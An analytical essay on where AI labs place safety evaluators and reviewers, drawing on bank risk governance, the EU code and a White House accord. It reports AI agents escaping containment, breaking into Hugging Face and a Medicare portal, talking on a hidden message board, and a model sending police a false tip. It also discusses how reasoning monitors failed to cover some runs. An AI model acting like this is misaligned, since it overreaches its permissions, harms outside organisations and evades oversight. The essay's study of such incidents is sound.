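California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives safety staff ways to raise a concern without going through their boss. It protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A junior evaluator at a Californian lab may therefore have a clearer legal route than a control specialist whose bank only encourages people to speak up.

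### Who decides on a release?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders that recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group does second-line work, since it reviews and challenges but doesn't build the model. It would be less independent than a bank's risk function if its members also led the teams whose models it reviewed.

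OpenAI gave the group a similar role in its May 2026 framework. When the company accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it writes down its reasoning and what might later invalidate it. Recommendations from the group and from outside experts inform this document "as available and appropriate", which leaves the company plenty of discretion.

Anthropic has given the job to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive both had to approve a release, so the officer could block one rather than only advise against it. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. In October 2024 Anthropic had given the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understood the models and was senior enough to stop a release, but he would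 have been judging work that he helped to lead. A bank would have the same problem if its head of mortgages also served as chief risk officer. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

Google DeepMind uses councils to oversee safety. The February 2025 version of its safety framework required a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability, and listed the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that might approve the plan. The company's chief operating officer has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, a co-founder and senior scientist, has led the AGI Safety Council. The company has not disclosed how often either council has refused a plan.

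### OpenAI's new controls

OpenAI changed its arrangements considerably in 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, one of its research models escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework by August, so the April 2025 division of responsibilities may not last.

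On 18 November OpenAI set out its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model goes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. It must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

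The older system concentrated on public release, and the review before staff can use a model fills a gap in it. A model that OpenAI's employees use for real work can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so a mistake at that stage could do serious harm before any customer has used the model.

Several of the new controls, like the margin rules Credit Suisse introduced after Archegos, work regardless of where safety staff sit. Models train without internet access, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, the system halts the job automatically. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has left the stop function out of her program.

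People still have to decide what to do in cases that no automatic rule covers. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a flaw in the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours after that. A faster switch shortens the time between the order to stop and the halt, but it doesn't help an employee decide whether to interrupt an expensive training run.

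OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also argues that researchers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The research team is the natural author because it knows most about the run, but it also wants to continue, so a safety case needs a critical reader who works for somebody else.

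### Teams that companies dissolved

OpenAI has repeatedly created separate safety teams and then broken them up. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024 and the company dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply across its research.

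Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the computing power the company had promised. OpenAI's leaders replied that they took the risks seriously and had more to do.

By the four tests, however, Superalignment was never a second line. It did research under the company's chief scientist and had no published power over releases. Its members lost both a leader with unusual standing and their claim to a separate budget, but they were already on the research side of the company.

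The AGI Readiness team was closer to a second line, because it advised OpenAI on how prepared the company was for more powerful systems. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left and its members moved to other teams. Brundage wanted to publish more freely and thought he would be more independent outside the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. In February 2026 OpenAI also broke up Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation.

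OpenAI and Meta gave similar reasons for breaking up their Superalignment and Responsible AI teams. Both argued that safety work has more effect when it is done alongside the people building the systems. Critics answer that a team with its own leader and budget can object openly within the company, whereas twenty people spread across ten research groups have ten bosses to persuade. Both arguments can be right about the same reorganisation. The number of safety researchers might even rise afterwards, so the fact that OpenAI dissolved its safety team is a poor guide to how much safety work it does.

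### What Europe asks for

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the banks' rules. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and divides responsibility for their risks into four jobs: owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, providing assurance, and overseeing the whole arrangement.

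The drafters also described a division of labour they would accept as sufficient. The executives who run research or product development own the risks, and the managers under them are responsible at lower levels. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. That person must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that could create the risk. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance, and a board committee or another independent body provides oversight.

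This is effectively the three lines model, though the code doesn't use that name. Only the monitoring executive must have some independence from research. Anthropic, for example, could not have given Kaplan that role while he led its science, but it could have kept him as Responsible Scaling Officer and named someone else as the monitoring executive. The code doesn't require alignment researchers or evaluators to leave the research organisation. It asks companies to give staff who assess risks enough independence to do so without bias, and to protect people who raise concerns.

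A company could therefore meet the condition with one well-placed executive and a small staff, while every evaluator still worked for the head of research. The executive would depend on those evaluators for information, as Wells Fargo's corporate chief risk officer depended on the Community Bank's own risk officer.

### What the White House asks for

The American commitments are newer and vaguer. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally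 binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way of enforcing it.

The deadlines came on 3 December, after officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had signed the accord for his AI company, xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, which appear below beside the equivalent parts of the other two schemes.

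| Job | Schuett's proposal | EU code | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manage the risk | Research leads and the executives above them | Executives who run research or products, and their managers | Internal controls; plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Support, monitor and challenge | Risk, legal and compliance teams under a chief risk officer | An executive who doesn't also run research or products | Internal team by 31 December 2026 |
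| Provide assurance | Internal audit, with outside auditors as an addition | Head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | External auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Oversee | The board | A board committee or other independent body | Independent board committee, which aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A Line 1.5 unit might fit in the second layer. The signatories agreed to "empower" an internal team to ensure that controls work and that someone fixes any problems, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text. They described the auditor and the board committee as "independent", but not this team. The December wording, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, specifies only an internal team "to monitor model safety". The signatories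 made no promise about whom the team's head would report to, so a company could put the team inside research and still comply with the accord.

Outside auditors would make up for some of that. But Schuett thought they should supplement internal auditors rather than replace them, because outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and an audit captures only one moment. The accord mentions reports from internal auditors but does not require anyone to appoint them. Stan points out that the outside auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The companies have promised to hire them a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to test against except the company's own plan.

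## Does placing safety staff inside AI research teams help or weaken them?

The White House accord and the European code both allow AI companies to keep evaluators and alignment researchers inside their research organisations. People who have done those jobs disagree about whether companies should. The trade-off is the same one that banks face, because staff inside a team hear about problems earlier but are less free to object to them. But safety researchers often help build what they check, which a bank's control specialists seldom do.

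### The case for embedding

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that safety researchers need to work where companies train very capable models, because some dangers may appear only in those models and some safety methods work only on large ones. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, which also justifies building such models. But outside investigators did face limits on access in August 2026, when OpenAI let three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that the researchers had six days. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of events "shifted greatly" near the end, when they obtained much fuller data at OpenAI's premises.

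People outside the research team can be given access too, though. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that companies should let outside auditors examine a model's inner workings and the records of how it was made. So even if safety staff need access to training runs, that doesn't justify having the research lead set their pay.

Some useful knowledge is never recorded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had software checking models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. Someone who helped run those tests might well have known about this gap. A reviewer at head office who had only heard about the monitoring could easily have assumed that it covered the tests too.

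Embedded staff can also influence a model while it is still easy to change. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, makes a version of this argument. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The paper warned that some training choices could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading, and recommended that developers consider this risk when deciding how to train a model. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can object that its reasoning makes no sense, but fixing it may then require training the model again. For this kind of problem, late review seems to me a poor substitute for involving safety staff early.

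Some safety work is also research. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of which of two results is better, partly to make the systems follow human intentions. OpenAI later used the method on its language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of one more than 100 times larger. A compliance department would probably not have invented this method. But it also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell, and critics think it sped up the race to build them. Christiano has defended the work, but anyone who helped to develop the method would be an awkward choice to judge whether it had made a particular model safe.

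Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has made a gloomier case for having safety staff inside AI companies. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagined a company in too much of a hurry to accept precautions that would slow it down significantly, with about ten employees who worry about losing control of its models. He argued that they could still get measures adopted if these took little time or effort and didn't annoy their colleagues much. If he is right, embedding safety staff is worthwhile even at a company that would never let them stop a release.

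### The case against

Embedded staff share their team's deadlines. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week and, according to one person involved, had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. A separate testing team would have faced the same launch date unless it had the power to delay it.

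Leike's complaint that his Superalignment team struggled to get computing power follows an older pattern. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic people to build safeguards, gave their work priority for a while, and then gradually cut their funding as commercial pressure grew. The sums are growing at AI companies. OpenAI's new safety monitoring increases its computing overhead during development by 20%, eWeek reports. That would add $100 million to a project with $500 million of computing, and a research lead who had to pay it from her own budget would have a strong reason to look for runs that could do without monitoring.

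Pay in company shares gives staff another reason to stay quiet, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. If an evaluator holds $2 million of shares and a delayed release lowers the company's value by 0.5%, the delay costs her $10,000. Her manager can cost her much more with a bad rating or a smaller award of new shares. In the clearest case of shares discouraging criticism, the pressure came from contract terms rather than the share price. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, chose to give up shares he had already earned so that he could criticise the company, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public.

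Companies also control what their employees publish, whether they work in a research team or a separate safety department. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. That is one former employee's view, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former staff said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Companies do have good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a paper on how a model escaped could help somebody repeat it.

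Embedded safety staff also face the problem of judging their colleagues' work. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board after it briefly dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. The next year they wrote in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Jackson and Ford make a similar but narrower point about the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI chose the investigators and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier and continued afterwards. An embedded evaluator is in a weaker position than those investigators, who had another employer to go back to.

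A reporting line outside research would therefore help most with budgets, appraisals and judging colleagues. It would do little about deadlines or publication, which depend on decisions made higher up.

### How far does the bank evidence carry over?

AI research teams have the same incentives as banks. A researcher who designed a training method has the same reason to overlook its faults as a loan officer who has vouched for a borrower for years. An evaluator whose boss wants a release is about as unlikely to be thanked for delaying it as a control specialist who delays a new mortgage.

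The measured results apply less well to AI companies. Berg could measure what risk managers achieved because he had thousands of similar loans to compare and soon knew which had defaulted. An AI company releases a few major models a year, each different from the last, and has no equivalent of a default rate for comparing them. Its reviewers get little practice, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether the reviewers are effective.

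A large American bank also has government examiners on its premises all year. They can demand documents, and the OCC's case against Russ Anderson at Wells Fargo was based partly on what she had told them. Even a timid control specialist has to consider that an examiner might ask about the missing phone calls. AI companies have no resident government supervisor. The closest thing is a pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out rules for resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. This could give embedded staff someone independent to talk to. But OpenAI set up the pilot itself and, unlike a bank, can send its outside assessors away.

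Few outsiders have the skill to do this work. The three Hugging Face investigators had well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries, too many to read, so they relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity. Skilled people are also scarce inside the companies, so moving them into a separate department weakens the research teams. If a company has 20 people who can tell whether a model is hiding something and moves ten of them into a review department, the research teams lose half of their best observers.

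Another difference is who gets hurt. Credit Suisse lost its own money on Archegos, so its executives had a financial reason to listen to their risk staff, though they didn't. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, those organisations bore much of the harm. Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts are a closer comparison than Archegos, because customers bore the direct harm while the branches met their sales goals. The risk officer's reporting line also seemed to matter more at Wells Fargo. So, if anything, an AI company's reviewers need more independence than the bank evidence suggests.

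### What happened to the warnings in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their AI agents had taken actions nobody had asked for on outside computer systems. The dates give a rough idea of how well each company passed on bad news.

| Incident | When did someone at the company notice? | When did it act or tell outsiders? | Where did the people who noticed work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
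| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | One team saw early signs in late May, another on 27 June | Began a wider investigation on 19 July; disclosed its role on 21 July | OpenAI has not named the teams |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | Emailed the Australian agency on 10 September | The security team recorded it; its place relative to research is not public |
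| OpenAI agent in training reaches the internet, 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Stopped the run about two and a half hours later | Not public |
| Anthropic's Claude sends police a false tip, July | Roughly two months passed before the company found and reported it | Anthropic published its wider findings on 9 October | Not public |

The Hugging Face dates are the most informative. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to a makeshift message board and, in some cases, getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Jackson and Ford report that another team found related evidence on 27 June, after an automated warning. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident following a system failure, but according to OpenAI the leaders who handled it did not realise the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. The break-in at Hugging Face came six days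 later. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion, three days before an alert at OpenAI led staff to the cause.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The people who noticed something in May did so about six weeks before it. This comparison probably looks worse in hindsight, because one agent's odd message may have seemed trivial among the many strange things that models do in training. Still, the people who needed the information in July didn't have it, even though somebody else did.

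We can't tell from this whether embedding failed. If the team in May consisted of embedded safety researchers, they noticed early, as advocates of embedding expect, and the company failed to use what they had noticed. If they were engineers who looked after the servers, the episode has more to do with how OpenAI shared information than with where it put its safety staff. OpenAI has not said which they were, or whether anyone on the team tried to warn someone more senior.

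The company has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule helps junior employees, who no longer have to persuade anyone that the danger is real before the activity is paused.

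An early test of the rule came on 20 September, when the agent in training reached the internet. If OpenAI classed that alert as one of the most severe, its staff missed the target by about two hours. They may not have been reluctant to act, since the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also mentions a failed kill switch.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. After stopping the affected run, OpenAI also decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all tool use by them. It was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)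 reports that Toner had called the first one a positive sign. These expensive decisions are the best evidence that a safety concern at OpenAI can stop research, but OpenAI has not published who proposed them or whether the research leaders agreed.

### Australia's three months

The Medicare case is a clearer example of delay after discovery. According to emails and texts tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges by date, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for 54 days. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company then took another 29 days, more than a third of the total wait, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

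OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a full account once its investigation was complete, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). People often delay bad news for this reason without meaning to hide anything, because another week of checking seems sensible to them. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI took "way too long", according to the headline of Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026).

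The Australian government wasn't quick either. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. A fixed deadline for telling the affected organisation, counted from the day a company first suspects a breach, would have helped more here than moving OpenAI's safety staff to another department.

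Anthropic's case is smaller, and less is known about it. In July 2026 its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The first problem was that nobody at the company noticed the tip, so the case supports watching evaluations closely more than it supports giving safety staff a different boss.

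### Three dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a four-page letter in which the three urged OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to close monitoring and to honour its promise to bring in outside auditors. They also wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak".

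OpenAI and the three employees it fired disagree about the reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. Balesni said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and that he had shared no company secrets. The third, Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

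OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company may fairly dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, and safety staff handle a lot of them. But an investigator who works with outsiders has to share information as part of the job. Unless the company writes down beforehand what investigators may share, almost any cautious colleague will share less.

Korbak also said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Reporting to a safety department, then, doesn't necessarily protect a person who upsets the company. But more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Many staff were evidently willing to speak publicly as part of a large group, though it is harder for a single evaluator to object to a particular release.

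### One release, three designs

Suppose a company plans to release a new model for long office tasks in four weeks. In 2% of such tasks, the model turns off the log of its actions. Fixing this would delay the release by two weeks and cost the company $20 million in sales. Releasing the model without the fix would cause an expected $60 million in harm, of which customers and other outsiders would bear $54 million and the company $6 million. Delay is better overall, but the company would expect to lose less by releasing on time.

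If the company has only embedded evaluators, an evaluator in the research team uses the model every day and has a 98% chance of seeing the fault at least once in 200 long tasks. She tells the research lead the same afternoon, and they may find a quicker fix. But if the fix needs the full two weeks, the lead decides whether to delay, having already promised the chief executive a date. If leads agree to a delay in 40% of such cases, the company catches and fixes the fault about 39% of the time.

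**With only a separate review team**, reviewers outside research receive the model a week before release and have time to run 50 long tasks. They have a 64% chance of seeing the fault. If they see it, they are willing to delay the release 80% of the time, because none of them has promised anyone a release date. The chance that they both see the fault and are willing to delay is therefore about 51%. In most of the other cases, they haven't noticed anything wrong.

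**Embedded staff with a separate reviewer who can delay release.** The evaluator again finds the fault 98% of the time, and her test results go to the reviewer automatically. When she finds it, the research lead agrees to a delay 40% of the time. When the lead doesn't agree, the reviewer reads the results and orders a delay 80% of the time. The company now fixes the fault in about 86% of cases.

| Design | Chance that the company fixes the fault before release |
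| --- | --- |
| Embedded only | 39% |
| Separate only | 51% |
| Both, with the evaluator's results going straight to the reviewer | 86% |
| Both, but the research lead decides what the reviewer sees | 39% |

In the last row, the lead reports only the problems she would have fixed anyway, and the reviewer runs no tests of her own, so the second team the company paid for has made it no safer. Wells Fargo's corporate chief risk officer was in much the same position as the reviewer.

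I invented these percentages, and the ranking of the first two designs depends on them. If research leads agreed to a delay 60% of the time, embedding alone would do better than separate review. The 86% is probably too high as well, because a case that doesn't convince the lead may not convince the reviewer either. A reviewer with this power will also delay some harmless models, with each delay costing $20 million. But the advantage of the combined design doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because it comes from having the person with the best view of the model report to someone who hasn't promised a launch date.

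### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Protected pay has the most direct support, from Cole and colleagues' experiment with loan officers and Berg's study of risk managers on fixed salaries. An AI company could pay its release reviewer in cash, or award her shares on a fixed scale that research managers can't change. Shares would still give her some interest in the share price, but the earlier example suggests that her manager's power over future awards matters more. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement at an AI company.

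The evidence for a solid reporting line outside research is decent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the line. Berg's risk managers had a separate line, but they also had fixed pay and a veto. Credit Suisse's independent credit team had the line and still gave way. Turnover weakens the line's protection further, because an evaluator whose protector has just left is in much the same position as one who never had a protector. Axios reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety work. I would give the solid line to whoever can delay a release, and worry less about moving every evaluator.

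Some evidence from bank loan officers supports rotating staff, but rotation would take AI companies a lot of time because a specialist may need months to learn a new model. A less time-consuming version would be to bar people from judging any model whose training they helped to design.

The evidence for whistleblower protection is better than one might expect, though it comes from fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% elsewhere. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, which suggests that rewards matter as well as protection. California's AI law offers only protection. Protection also works best for someone with proof of a clear offence. An evaluator with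 a bad feeling about a model has no such proof, and her employer can always give another reason for dismissing her. A pretext would at least be harder to use if the company had to give written reasons and get the board's approval before removing a senior safety reviewer. Many banks already need their board's approval to remove a chief risk officer.

The evidence for direct access to the board is weaker, because the board's risk committee was only one part of the index that Ellul and Yerramilli used. The value of access also depends on who sits on the board. Fortune noted in 2024 that three members of OpenAI's board who focused on the safety of advanced AI had lost their seats after the failed attempt to remove Altman.

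Reserving computing power for safety teams has the least evidence behind it. The computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team reportedly never arrived. The idea may still be good, but a promise doesn't secure computing power if research managers can postpone it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory dealt with a similar problem by delaying projects that couldn't fund their reserves. OpenAI now does something comparable for one kind of safety work by requiring monitoring on all training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. A research lead has to fund the monitoring before starting such a run, so safety researchers don't have to ask her for the money.
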